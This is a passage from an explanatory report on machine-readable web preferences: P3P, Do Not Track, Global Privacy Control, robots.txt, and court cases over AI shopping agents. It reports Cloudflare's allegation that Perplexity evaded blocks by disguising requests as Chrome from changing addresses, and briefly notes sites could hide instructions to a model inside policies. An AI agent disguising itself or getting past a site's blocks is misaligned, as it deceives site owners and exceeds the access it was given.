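P3P's designers knew that it could not make sites keep their word. Cranor and colleagues wrote in 2000 that P3P had no technical means of doing so, and that laws or self-regulatory programmes could provide enforcement. In a 1999 book that Microsoft quotes, Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, wrote that a company that breaks its published promise has acted fraudulently and that conventional law should deal with it. In 2002, regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was a representation that consumers could rely on. Yet by 2010, according to Leon and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission had not brought a case over a deceptive machine-readable policy, although it apparently had the authority to do so.

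Weak browser support made this worse. *P3P sucks* (2007), a programmer's complaint about the standard, says that only Internet Explorer 6 and 7 supported it and that they checked only the compact policy. Sites thus had a practical reason to satisfy that filter but little reason to write the full policy. Support from other browsers might have encouraged better policies, but if those browsers had copied Microsoft's filter, they would have accepted the same meaningless policies.

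P3P's vocabulary caused trouble for both companies and users. A company's lawyers had to fit its rules on keeping data into one of five tokens, and regulators might hold the company to the result. The legal force of a browser's simplified version was also uncertain. Users faced too many distinctions. The compact vocabulary has 12 purposes, 6 kinds of recipient and 17 categories of data, which makes 1,224 combinations without counting how long a site keeps the data or whether people can opt out. Leon and colleagues report that the vast majority of users never changed the default privacy settings. Most people's software therefore followed settings that Microsoft had chosen, which is a weak form of user autonomy even when the software applies those settings correctly.

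These difficulties might have been manageable if the system had rewarded honest policies. But Internet Explorer blocked cookies from third-party sites that sent no policy or admitted to marketing without offering a choice, while it accepted cookies from a site that sent the meaningless token HONK. The system could fail without anyone intending harm. A programmer whose shopping cart stopped working inside a frame could fix it by copying a line from Microsoft's support page, even if that line didn't describe the site's practices.

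Some privacy campaigners suspected from the start that P3P would mainly help companies put off privacy legislation. EPIC found that it fell short of baseline standards for privacy protection and would make it harder for people to protect their privacy. World Privacy Forum's *Many Failures* includes P3P in its history of privacy self-regulation. Congress passed no general privacy law in the decade after the Recommendation, though many other things stood in the way of one. The working group included privacy advocates and data protection commissioners, so the campaigners' charge is fairer as a description of how companies could use P3P than of why its designers built it.

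Cranor and her co-authors concluded in 2010 that companies lacked sufficient incentives to publish accurate policies, and that users could not rely on the policies unless regulators acted. In 2012 she called standard mechanisms for privacy notice and choice necessary but not sufficient without enforcement. The later history of browser signals mostly supports her view.

### Do Not Track and cookie banners

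With Do Not Track, the user made the statement instead of the site. In 2011, browsers began to offer a setting that added the header "DNT: 1" to every request, asking the site not to track the visitor. Sites no longer had to describe their privacy practices in tokens, but they were free to ignore the request, much as automated visitors can ignore a site's robots.txt file.

Advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates could not agree on what counted as tracking. In 2012 Microsoft turned the Do Not Track signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertisers refused to honour it, objecting that a default did not express the user's choice. They had a point about consent, but the same point applies to tracking people who have never chosen anything. A California law of 2013 required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by disclosing that it did nothing.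 The W3C closed its working group in January 2019 without enough support to finish the standard.

European law requires consent for most cookies that a site does not strictly need. Because there was no signal that sites had to respect, each site asked for consent itself, and cookie banners became a routine part of browsing. P3P was supposed to spare people from considering each site's privacy policy, but banners ask them to do nearly that, and whoever designs the banner usually profits when they accept. People also become habituated to banners, the same problem that makes approval prompts less effective over time.

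### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is another header, "Sec-GPC: 1", but users send it to make a narrower request, that sites not sell their data or share it for advertising across sites. California's privacy regulations require businesses that sell or share personal information to treat the signal as a valid opt-out, and Colorado and several other states have similar requirements. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general alleged, among other things, that it had ignored opt-outs sent through Global Privacy Control.

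The signal avoids P3P's worst weakness because the browser does not have to evaluate a website's description of its own practices. The law defines what the site must do, and a regulator can test whether it does. But users still can't see whether a particular site complies, and a one-bit signal expresses much less than Sheila's instructions did. For example, she could not use it to object to a shop keeping her telephone number for ten years.

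Browsers have also been slow to offer the opt-out signal. Brave and Firefox include it, but when California's legislature took up the issue, Chrome, Edge and Safari had no built-in setting, so their users needed an extension. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the subject in 2024 and signed a narrower one, the Opt Me Out Act, in October 2025. From January 1, 2027, browser makers must include an easy-to-find setting for sending an opt-out signal. The setting can be off by default, so people will still have to find it and know what it does.

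The European Commission has tried twice to move privacy choices into the browser. Its 2017 proposal for an ePrivacy Regulation would have required browsers to offer users a setting to prevent third-party tracking, but the member states and Parliament never agreed on a final text, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed requiring websites to accept machine-readable signals that give or refuse consent, and requiring the larger browser makers to let users send them. Media companies would be exempt, so people would still see banners on news sites. A site would also have to let visitors refuse with a single click and wait at least six months before asking again. The proposal will take effect only if Parliament and the member states adopt it.

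### Language models as privacy assistants

A language model removes one obstacle P3P faced, since it can read a privacy policy in ordinary prose. Sheila could tell an agent that she doesn't want shops to pass on her number, and the agent could check the shop's policy before filling in the form. Nobody would have to translate the policy into tokens or her wishes into ordered rules.

Using a model to read policies does not remove the other obstacles. Even a model that reads a policy perfectly will reach a false conclusion if the policy is false. Sites that wrote headers to satisfy Internet Explorer's filter could also write policies to satisfy a model, or hide instructions to the model in them. APPEL resolved conflicting wishes in a way that someone could look up, whereas a model may resolve the same conflict differently each time.

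An agent that shops on the Web will also encounter cookie banners. If its task is to order breakfast, clicking "accept all" may be the quickest way to complete the order, and the user probably never thought about cookies when delegating the task. A standing instruction to refuse all optional cookies would help. The models Pochampally tested followed written policies almost without error, though in simpler cases than a banner designed to make refusing difficult.

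An agent that helps protect a user's privacy can also expose the user's data to its provider. Internet Explorer compared policies with preferences on the user's own computer. An agent that runs on its provider's computers, as ChatGPT agent does, gives the provider access to the pages it visits and whatever it types into them. A user who gets its help with a shop's data practices therefore gives another company a record of the shopping. An agent's browser can send the Global Privacy Control signal without interpreting privacy policies, although the signal obliges only businesses that the relevant laws cover.

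## The robots exclusion standard and conduct toward websites

Website owners can also state their wishes to software through robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch. The file dates from 1994, three years before work on P3P began. Most automated visitors at the time were crawlers, also called robots or spiders, which fetch a page, then the pages it links to, and so on.

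### How robots.txt began

In 1993 and 1994 some robots swamped servers with rapid requests, and others fetched the same files repeatedly. Some got lost in endless pages generated by a script, or requested addresses that triggered an action, such as casting a vote. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) gives these incidents as the reason for a common rule. Martijn Koster looked after the web server of the software company Nexor. In the week he was writing *Robots in the Web* (Koster, 1995), a robot crashed the server with 170 requests in a row.

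Koster proposed a remedy in 1993, and on June 30, 1994, most of the robot authors on a mailing list agreed on a version of it. Koster (1994) announced it three days later and reported that most robots in operation already used it or would soon. A site's owner would list the parts of the site that robots should avoid in a file at a fixed address. Any existing server could offer the file, and a robot could learn the rules with a single request. One drawback was that only the server's administrator could edit the file, not the people who wrote individual pages.

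No standards body had approved the rules, and The Web Robots Pages described them as "not enforced by anybody". Koster relied on public pressure, and he kept a list of active robots so that site owners could look up unfamiliar ones. An O'Reilly programming manual compared the robots.txt file to a "Do Not Disturb" sign rather than a locked door. It warned that programmers who ignored it would at best be called cads and at worst have angry complaints sent to their bosses.

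### What else early writers asked of a robot

Koster (1993), in *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, asked robot writers to do much more than stay out of forbidden pages. They should first consider whether they needed a robot at all. If they did, they should name it in the User-Agent header, the line in which a browser identifies itself to a site, and put their own email address in another header. The robot should fetch one page a minute, or preferably one every five minutes. Its writer should publish the results so that others need not run their own robots. If a site owner objected, the writer should keep the robot away and not lecture the owner about the project's value. Koster was especially angry about a person who had gone around a barrier to prove that barriers don't work.

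Koster also told robot writers to stay at their machines while the robot ran and to suspend it when they went away, since nobody else could fix what it did. People now use agents so that they don't have to supervise the work. The person who wrote a robot was usually also its provider and user, and so could carry out every duty on Koster's list. Today, an agent's user normally can't set its speed or change the name it gives to websites, and its provider doesn't choose the task. Koster also told robot writers to keep their robots away from search boxes and forms, but an agent that buys groceries has to use them.

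David Eichmann, who ran a crawler at the University of Houston–Clear Lake, divided these programs by whom they serve. In *Ethical Web Agents* (Eichmann, 1994), a "service agent" gathers information for many people, as a search engine's crawler does, and a "user agent" works for one person. Eichmann wanted both to be traceable to their operators and to limit their pace. He also wanted service agents to share their results, keep them accurate and respect the constraints that server operators set. He did not list that last duty for user agents, but he did want them to send appropriate questions to appropriate servers and to keep a user's request from having unexpected consequences. Eichmann thought agents were so useful that people would use them even if the agents had to imitate human visitors to avoid detection.

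Koster came to nearly the opposite view. He doubted that the community would accept robots that work for one person, because they put a load on other people's servers and benefit only that person, whereas public robots give something back. He also thought nobody should distribute them to ordinary users, because there would be too many users and some would be careless. He compared a simple one to a customer who walks into every shop in the area asking for books without first looking in the Yellow Pages. Agents that start from a search engine largely avoid that criticism, but his worry about the number of users has become more serious.

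### How the protocol works

*A Method for Web Robots Control* (Koster, 1996) was a fuller specification, but the draft expired in June 1997. The rules became a formal standard only in September 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published them as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022). A crawler following the standard first fetches robots.txt from the top level of the site. It then looks for a group of rules headed by its own name, ignoring capitalization, and merges the groups if there are several. If no group has its name, it uses the group marked with an asterisk. If that is missing too, no rules apply.

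The crawler then compares each rule in its group with the start of the page's address, and the rule with the longest match decides. If an "allow" rule and a "disallow" rule match equally well, the crawler should follow the "allow" rule. If nothing matches, it may fetch the page. Suppose that a shop has this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
Disallow: /reviews/
Allow: /reviews/coffee

User-agent: PriceBot
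Disallow: /reviews/
```

Two programs visit the shop, PriceBot and BreakfastBot, which the file does not mention.

| Visitor | Page | Matching rules in its group | May it fetch the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakfastBot | /products/jam | None | Yes |
| BreakfastBot | /reviews/tea | Disallow: /reviews/ | No |
| BreakfastBot | /reviews/coffee-machines | Disallow: /reviews/ (9 characters) and Allow: /reviews/coffee (15 characters) | Yes |
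| PriceBot | /reviews/coffee-machines | Disallow: /reviews/ | No |
| PriceBot | /account/orders | None | Yes |

The last row may surprise the shop's owner, because PriceBot has its own group and therefore ignores the general group, including the ban on /account/. To apply the ban to PriceBot, the owner has to repeat it in PriceBot's group. The order of the rules makes no difference, whereas in P3P's preference language the first matching rule applied.

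If a site has no robots.txt file, the crawler may fetch anything. If the server returns an error code in the 500s, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. After a long failure, such as 30 days, it may treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy. A server that refuses to show robots.txt to a program usually returns the code 403, which is in the same range as "not found", so the protocol then lets the program try every page. Crawlers should not normally use a saved copy for more than 24 hours, so a new ban may take a day to take effect.

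Koster and colleagues state that robots.txt rules "are not a form of access authorization." They recommend passwords or similar measures for pages that need protection, and warn that listing a private path in robots.txt shows everyone where it is.

### A robot or a person's browser

When a user asks an agent whether a shop delivers on Sundays and the agent fetches one page of the shop's site, it is unclear whether the robots exclusion standard applies. RFC 9309 applies to crawlers, which it defines as automated clients, with search engines as the example, so it seems to cover the agent. But the 1994 document defined robots as programs that go through many pages by following links, and this agent followed none. Koster's early guidelines don't settle the question, since he called a robot "a kind of WWW browser".

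A longer errand is harder to classify. An agent looking for a good coffee machine for under $100 may open forty pages across several shops and choose every link itself. By the 1994 definition it is behaving like a robot, although a person asked for the result and is waiting for it. The person's request alone doesn't distinguish the agent from a crawler, because people start crawlers too. The more relevant questions seem to be how many pages the program fetches, who picks them, and whether anyone keeps the copies.

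The companies that run these programs have mostly decided for themselves when to follow robots.txt. *AI Pulse*, from the web delivery and security company Akamai, sorts AI visitors to websites into crawlers that collect training data, crawlers that index pages for search, fetchers that get a page when a user requests it, and agents that carry out tasks. Site owners can use robots.txt to control automatic crawlers from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the three companies' policies differ on programs that act at a user's request.

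| Company | Program | Written policy on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Google-Agent and other "user-triggered fetchers" | They generally ignore it |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | The rules "may not apply" |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | It follows the rules |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | The rules generally don't apply |

The summary of Perplexity's policy comes from Search Engine Journal, which also reports that Anthropic's commitment covers all three of its bots. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, OpenAI's documentation previously listed ChatGPT-User among the programs that robots.txt controls. OpenAI now says the rules may not apply because users initiate the program's actions.

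Google gives the same reason, but its category includes very different programs. Site Verifier fetches a page to confirm that the person asking controls the site, and another fetcher opens addresses that developers have supplied for their own browser extensions. Nobody is likely to mind if these ignore robots.txt. Google's overview describes fetchers as programs that typically make a single request on behalf of a user. Google-Agent navigates the web and performs actions, so the description and the justification fit it less well.

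Anthropic's policy gives site owners more control but can leave its users with incomplete answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs* quotes the company's warning that blocking Claude-User prevents Anthropic from retrieving a site's content for a user's query. Someone who asks for the cheapest coffee machine may then get an answer that omits any shop that blocks Claude-User, and will not know unless the agent lists the shops it could not read.

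### The site owners' case and the agent makers' case

Website owners argue that they pay for the server and should decide who uses it. Many sites earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or visitors who browse, and receive none of it when an agent reads a page and passes on two sentences. An owner may also object to the volume, since a million requests made for separate users put as much load on a server as a million from one crawler. Robots.txt gives owners an easy way to refuse, but only if the programs that fetch pages for users obey it.

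Agent makers reply that the visitor is the user, who could have opened the page in a browser without anyone consulting robots.txt. Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) compares an AI assistant to a human assistant who looks something up. The company says its agents fetch only what a user's question requires and do not store the pages or train models on them. It argues that treating every automated tool as suspect would also make email programs and web browsers suspect. In its view, people researching a medical condition would lose information, and access to the web would depend on whether some company had approved their tools.

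The agent makers' argument is strongest for tools like Google's Read Aloud, which fetches a page and speaks it to the user. A rule against it could keep someone who cannot see well from using a page that everyone else may read. The argument weakens as the agent makes more of the choices, because the user has not asked for most of the pages it opens. The comparison with a human assistant is also less helpful than it looks, since an assistant would normally be expected to leave a shop when asked. Site owners also cannot check whether a company discards the pages it fetches.

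Site owners also have a weaker case when they rely on an old ban on all robots. Robots.txt was meant for programs that go through whole sites, and someone who wrote such a ban in 2005 cannot have been thinking of a customer's shopping agent. An owner who names ChatGPT-User or Claude-User in the file has made a decision about those agents, which is much better evidence of what the owner wants than an old rule covering all robots.

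### Cloudflare and Perplexity

The dispute became public on August 4, 2025, when Cloudflare, which delivers websites and filters their traffic, accused Perplexity of disguising its visits. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their pages although they had banned it in robots.txt and blocked its two declared programs, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, in their firewalls.

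Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes a test of whether Perplexity obeys websites' bans on crawling. The company bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all robots in their robots.txt files, and added firewall rules against Perplexity's declared crawlers. When it then asked Perplexity about the sites, it received detailed answers about their content. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked the declared crawlers, requests arrived from another crawler that posed as Chrome on a Mac. These requests came from internet addresses outside Perplexity's published list, and the addresses changed when sites blocked them. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day, in addition to 20 to 25 million from the declared crawlers.

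When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, its ChatGPT-User agent read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare then removed the ban and showed a page saying access was blocked, and ChatGPT stopped again. Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised requests.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused it with other customers of BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud. It said it used BrowserBase only for specialised tasks, making fewer than 45,000 requests a day, and that the millions of other requests had nothing to do with it. It suggested that Cloudflare had either made a basic mistake or wanted publicity.

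This reply may well be right about the total number of requests, which outsiders could not check because Cloudflare did not publish its full method. But it does not explain why, in Cloudflare's test, Perplexity could describe pages that its declared programs could not open. Something else must have fetched those pages, and 45,000 requests a day would be more than enough for that. Cloudflare has its own interest in the matter, because it sells protection against bots. It also called the behaviour "crawling" although its employees had triggered the fetches by asking questions, so its test showed only how Perplexity handled users' requests.

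Perplexity's argument that it acts for users could justify ignoring robots.txt, but not pretending to be Chrome. Eichmann, who did not ask user agents to respect operators' constraints, still required them to identify themselves. A disguise prevents a site from recognising an agent and deciding whether to serve it. Users gain little more from the disguise than from an honest message that the site had refused. When Cloudflare's blocks worked, Perplexity put together less specific answers from other websites, and readers would need to know this to judge those answers.

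### Measuring who obeys

Website owners have begun to use robots.txt specifically against AI companies. About 13 percent of the 668,523 websites in a September 2026 HTTP Archive sample had rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. In August 2025, Cloudflare reported that more than two and a half million websites had used its tools to refuse AI training altogether.

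It is hard to measure how many programs obey robots.txt. A site's log shows which declared programs fetched a forbidden page, but a program that identifies itself as Chrome looks like a person browsing. Figures based on declared names therefore tend to overstate compliance. Akamai found that "evasive scrapers" generate nearly three times more traffic than AI bots, but this does not show how often they break a site's rules. Scrapers also serve many purposes besides AI, so the figure does not prove that the known AI companies are responsible.

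Agents that run inside the user's own browser are even harder to count. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that Comet, Perplexity's browser, appears to send its automated requests from the user's own computer. The requests come from a home internet address and carry Chrome's identification, because Comet is built on the same software as Chrome. To the site, the agent's clicks therefore look like the user's, even without any deliberate disguise. This fits the view that the agent is only a browser, but it leaves the site's owner with no distinct visitor to address in robots.txt.

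All three companies sell services for blocking, managing or charging bots, and benefit if website owners are worried. Their counts are also hard to repeat, because other researchers don't have access to the same traffic. Cloudflare's test on new domains is more useful as a model, because anyone with a few domains and a list of assistants could repeat it.

### Stating preferences and signing requests

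Part of the dispute arises because robots.txt can express so little. An owner may be happy for an agent to read a page for one customer but not for a company to train a model on it, and the file can distinguish the two only if the company uses a separate program for each. OpenAI does this, but owners then have to keep track of the programs' names. Narayanan and Warden, in *Web Crawlers and Privacy*, criticised the choice between "allow" and "deny" long before the current agents existed, because people may publish something and still not want anyone to archive it beyond a certain period.

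The IETF has taken up this problem under the name of usage preferences. Its work would let a site state what others may do with a page after fetching it, as well as whether they may fetch it. Cloudflare described the work in August 2025 as an effort to standardise extensions to robots.txt. RFC 9309 was still a "Proposed Standard" in May 2026, and its rules still only allow or disallow addresses. With a richer vocabulary, owners would not have to guess which program does what. But a preference about training is a request, and a site owner cannot see whether another company follows it on its own computers, so it would depend on honesty or law as much as P3P did.

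Signed identification deals with the narrower problem of impersonation. Anyone can write "ChatGPT-User" in a header, so sites have had to check the sender's internet address against a published list. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, an agent's provider signs each request with a secret key, and the site uses a matching public key to confirm who sent it. According to Cloudflare, ChatGPT agent was signing its requests by August 2025. TollBit (2026) reported in April that Google was experimenting with the method for Google-Agent. Cloudflare's *AI Bots* announced that sites could use Web Bot Auth to separate agents from other verified bots and admit one group while refusing the other.

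A valid signature shows that a request is genuine, but a missing one proves little, since ordinary people's browsers don't sign requests either. Signing helps honest agents prove who they are but doesn't expose disguised ones. A site could refuse all unsigned visitors that behave like programs, but it would sometimes turn away people.

Signing could also give considerable power to whoever decides which signatures count. Most owners won't judge hundreds of agents one by one and will accept the list of a company such as Cloudflare. Perplexity's complaint about approved tools would then have some merit, even though it is a poor fit for the conduct that Cloudflare described. A small developer's well-behaved agent could be shut out of much of the web because nobody has added it to the list yet. Owners could reduce this risk by accepting any agent that signs and keeps to a modest request rate,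 and blocking it only if it misbehaves, which is close to how Koster expected people to treat robots in 1993.

Koster and Eichmann wanted site owners to be able to reach the person responsible. A provider's signature identifies only the provider. This protects users, since shops could track them across the web if every request carried an email address. But it also means that only the provider can connect a complaint with the user whose task caused it.

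## Whether a user's permission is enough when a website objects

A shop can use a signature to identify which company's agent is visiting its website, but the signature doesn't settle whether the shop may turn the agent away when its user is a customer. Website owners and agent makers have disagreed about this since 1995, and American courts have given different answers.

### Price comparison and trespass

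BargainFinder was a shopping agent that Andersen Consulting put on the Web in 1995. When a user entered the name of an album, it checked the price at nine online music shops and listed the results. Pattie Maes and her colleagues later reported that a third of the shops blocked it. These shops did not want to compete on price alone, and the list left out everything else they offered. About the same number of little-known shops asked Andersen Consulting to include them.

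The shops that blocked BargainFinder had reason to worry, because a shop that pays for reviews loses money when customers read them and then buy wherever BargainFinder finds the lowest price. But blocking it also made the comparison less useful to shoppers, who had done nothing wrong by wanting to compare prices.

eBay took a similar dispute to court. Bidder's Edge ran a website where people could search more than a hundred auction sites at once, and its robots sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. When eBay blocked their internet addresses, Bidder's Edge sent the requests through other computers. In May 2000 a federal judge in California, Ronald Whyte, ordered it to stop. He found that eBay would probably win on a claim of trespass to chattels, an old legal remedy against people who interfere with someone else's movable property.

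Bidder's Edge argued that it could not trespass on a website open to the public. Judge Whyte replied that the servers were private property and that eBay let the public use them on conditions, which excluded robots like these. The robots made only 1.1 to 1.5 percent of the requests eBay received, but he reasoned that allowing them would encourage other companies to do the same. A weakness of this argument is that it holds one visitor responsible for harm that others might do later. In 2003 California's Supreme Court narrowed the trespass claim in a case about a former Intel employee's mass emails, ruling that it requires actual or threatened harm to the computers or their functioning.

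eBay and Bidder's Edge had earlier tried to agree on a licence. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to search its site only when a user requested a search, which would have reduced the load. Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings regularly into its own database so that searches would be faster. An agent that looks up a product for one user does roughly what eBay was prepared to license, though eBay still expected such searches to need its permission.

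### When the user lends a password

Power Ventures ran a site that combined a person's contacts from several social networks, and Facebook users gave it access to their accounts. In December 2008 it used this access for a promotion that sent invitations to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent a letter demanding that it stop and blocked its IP address, but Power Ventures continued from other addresses.

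Facebook sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, which makes accessing a computer without authorisation a crime in many circumstances and also lets victims sue. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Facebook on the CFAA claim. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, a site may revoke a company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords, and continuing to access the site after a letter like Facebook's is unauthorised.

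The judges compared the case to a bank customer lending a friend the key to a safe deposit box. If the friend arrives with a shotgun and the bank bans him, the customer's permission doesn't entitle him to come back in.

This comparison is persuasive largely because the friend carries a shotgun, which endangers everyone in the bank. If he came unarmed and the bank turned him away because it wanted the customer to come in person and see its advertisements, the customer would have a fair complaint. But the court's rule did not depend on why the site objected.

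### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an agent, the Assistant, which can shop in the user's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products had no authorisation to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a distinct name in the User-Agent header that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon tried technical blocks and sent a formal letter, then sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar Californian law, the CDAFA.

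Amazon said that the Assistant created security risks, hid that software was doing the shopping, and made the store worse for customers. Space Daily reported Amazon's complaints that the Assistant ignored personalised recommendations and made mistakes about delivery times. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, claimed that Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" in the store.

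On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a court decides the case. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered users' password-protected accounts with the users' permission "but without authorization by Amazon", which was enough under the *Power Ventures* rule. But she considered it a close question, and the Ninth Circuit paused her order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

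### The Ninth Circuit's answer

A panel of three judges cancelled the injunction on August 4, 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what Amazon had to show, including that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer, that it lacked authorisation, and that the loss came to at least $5,000 in a year. Chesney's order had concentrated on authorisation. The panel thought Amazon would probably fail on the first of these requirements, because Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers.

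That conclusion depended on how the Assistant works:

1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an instruction for the next step on the page.
4. The Assistant carries out the step in the user's browser, which contacts Amazon again if necessary.

Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, notes that the panel credited it with the clearest description of this arrangement. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser filling in a saved address. Amazon answered that the Assistant navigates the store on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* sets out both arguments.

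The panel accepted that Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but held that this did not amount to entering Amazon's computers. The Assistant could not have entered them either, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access and an agent is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (opinion quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). That left the user as the one who gained access.

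Calling the Assistant a tool does not by itself show who was using it. A burglar who sends a remote-controlled machine into a house is still to blame, even though the machine is not a person. The panel therefore also had to find that the user was the one using the Assistant, and that finding is open to argument. The user asks for coffee, but Perplexity's servers choose what to search for and which buttons to click. The comparison with a saved address fits poorly, because a browser that fills in a form does not decide which shop page to open next. The difficulty is clearer under the Californian law, which also covers a person who causes access, but the panel still treated the user as that person.

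It distinguished *Power Ventures* because the company's own systems in that case had caused messages to go out on Facebook. It found a closer match in a 2022 case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant is more active than the extension but has no direct connection to the shop, so it falls somewhere between the two.

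The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access to Amazon were a crime, its users might be guilty of helping, and the panel did not believe Congress had intended that. Amazon's evidence of harm also seemed weak. It had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

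The panel said it was not establishing a new legal regime for agents. It left open whether Amazon could win on other claims, such as trespass, and whether a more independent agent or a different design would change the result. It reviewed only a temporary order, so its view of the facts was provisional.

### If the user enters, the user may break the rules

The ruling protects Perplexity by treating the user as the one who acts. In a footnote, the panel added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* describes a section of those terms on agents, which covers software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* says the provisions address customers who use or enable an agent, and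 argues that if anyone is breaking them, the customers are.

A shopper who asks the Assistant for coffee may be breaking a contract they have never read. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could also bring anti-hacking claims against users. The panel's concern about criminal liability suggests that judges would resist such claims, but its reasoning doesn't rule them out. If the user is the one accessing Amazon's site and Amazon has withdrawn permission, the user could become the defendant in a dispute over whether that access was authorised.

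Amazon would gain little from suing people over a bag of coffee, and would more likely close their accounts. A company can face heavier consequences. hiQ, which copied public profiles from LinkedIn, won a well-known ruling under the CFAA in 2022, but then lost on a contract claim and accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray. The case shows that a contract claim can succeed where an anti-hacking claim fails, but it is weaker evidence about honest shoppers because hiQ's conduct had included fake profiles.

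Leaving the whole responsibility with the user would be unfair, because Perplexity knew that Amazon objected and decided how the Assistant would identify itself, while most users probably knew nothing about the dispute. In Maes's terms, they had delegated the shopping without understanding this limit. A provider could correct this by having its agent warn the user, before it logs in, that the shop forbids agents and may close the account. A user who then continues has made the decision themselves.

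### The same errand on the provider's computers

The panel's reasoning is harder to apply when the agent's browser does not run on the user's computer, as with ChatGPT agent. Suppose two people each ask an agent to reorder the same coffee, one using Comet and the other using ChatGPT agent. The shop gets nearly identical requests and ships the same parcel, but the second person's requests come from the provider's machine.

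| Arrangement, after the shop has objected | What contacts the shop | Anti-hacking claim against the provider |
|---|---|---|
| The user shops by hand in a browser | User's computer | No real basis |
| Comet's Assistant shops in the user's browser | User's computer | Unlikely to succeed, on the August ruling |
| An agent shops in a browser on the provider's servers | Provider's computer | Undecided, with more risk for the provider |
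| A crawler copies the shop's private pages for a database | Provider's computer | Strongest, as no user asked for the pages |

Cooley warns that agents that don't use the user's computer as a relay carry greater risk. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use.

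That is sensible legal advice, but it makes the result depend on what most users would consider a technicality. It also favours the design that shops find harder to recognise, since Comet's requests look like the user's own, while a provider can sign requests sent from its own servers. If courts follow the route of the data closely, the provider whose agent is easier to identify will face more legal risk.

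Courts could instead ask on whose behalf the agent is acting. Goldman mentions a case about Cablevision, a cable company that stored its customers' recordings on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. By analogy, someone who tells a remote agent to reorder coffee would be the one accessing the shop's website. Goldman also mentions Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG passed their requests through its own addresses to avoid blocks. A court may therefore treat a provider as a participant if it does enough to help its users.

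The errand test seems fairer to users, though it needs a limit. If an agent fetches the coffee page and the provider also keeps a copy to build a price database, the user asked for the purchase but not the database. The provider should answer for the database, much as Bidder's Edge did. Applying this test would require evidence of what happened on the provider's servers, which the shop cannot see.

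On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, and on September 10 the court left the ruling in place. Amazon then filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity had told the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted. If the allegation concerns how those servers communicate with Amazon, it disputes the fact on which the ruling depended.

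At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). This is consistent with the August ruling, because an employee who uses the Assistant at work is acting for Perplexity. On December 1, Eslinger reported that the judge had dropped parts of the amended suit but allowed the claims about iPhones and iPads to continue (2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon has not yet proved those claims.

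### What the shop can fairly ask for

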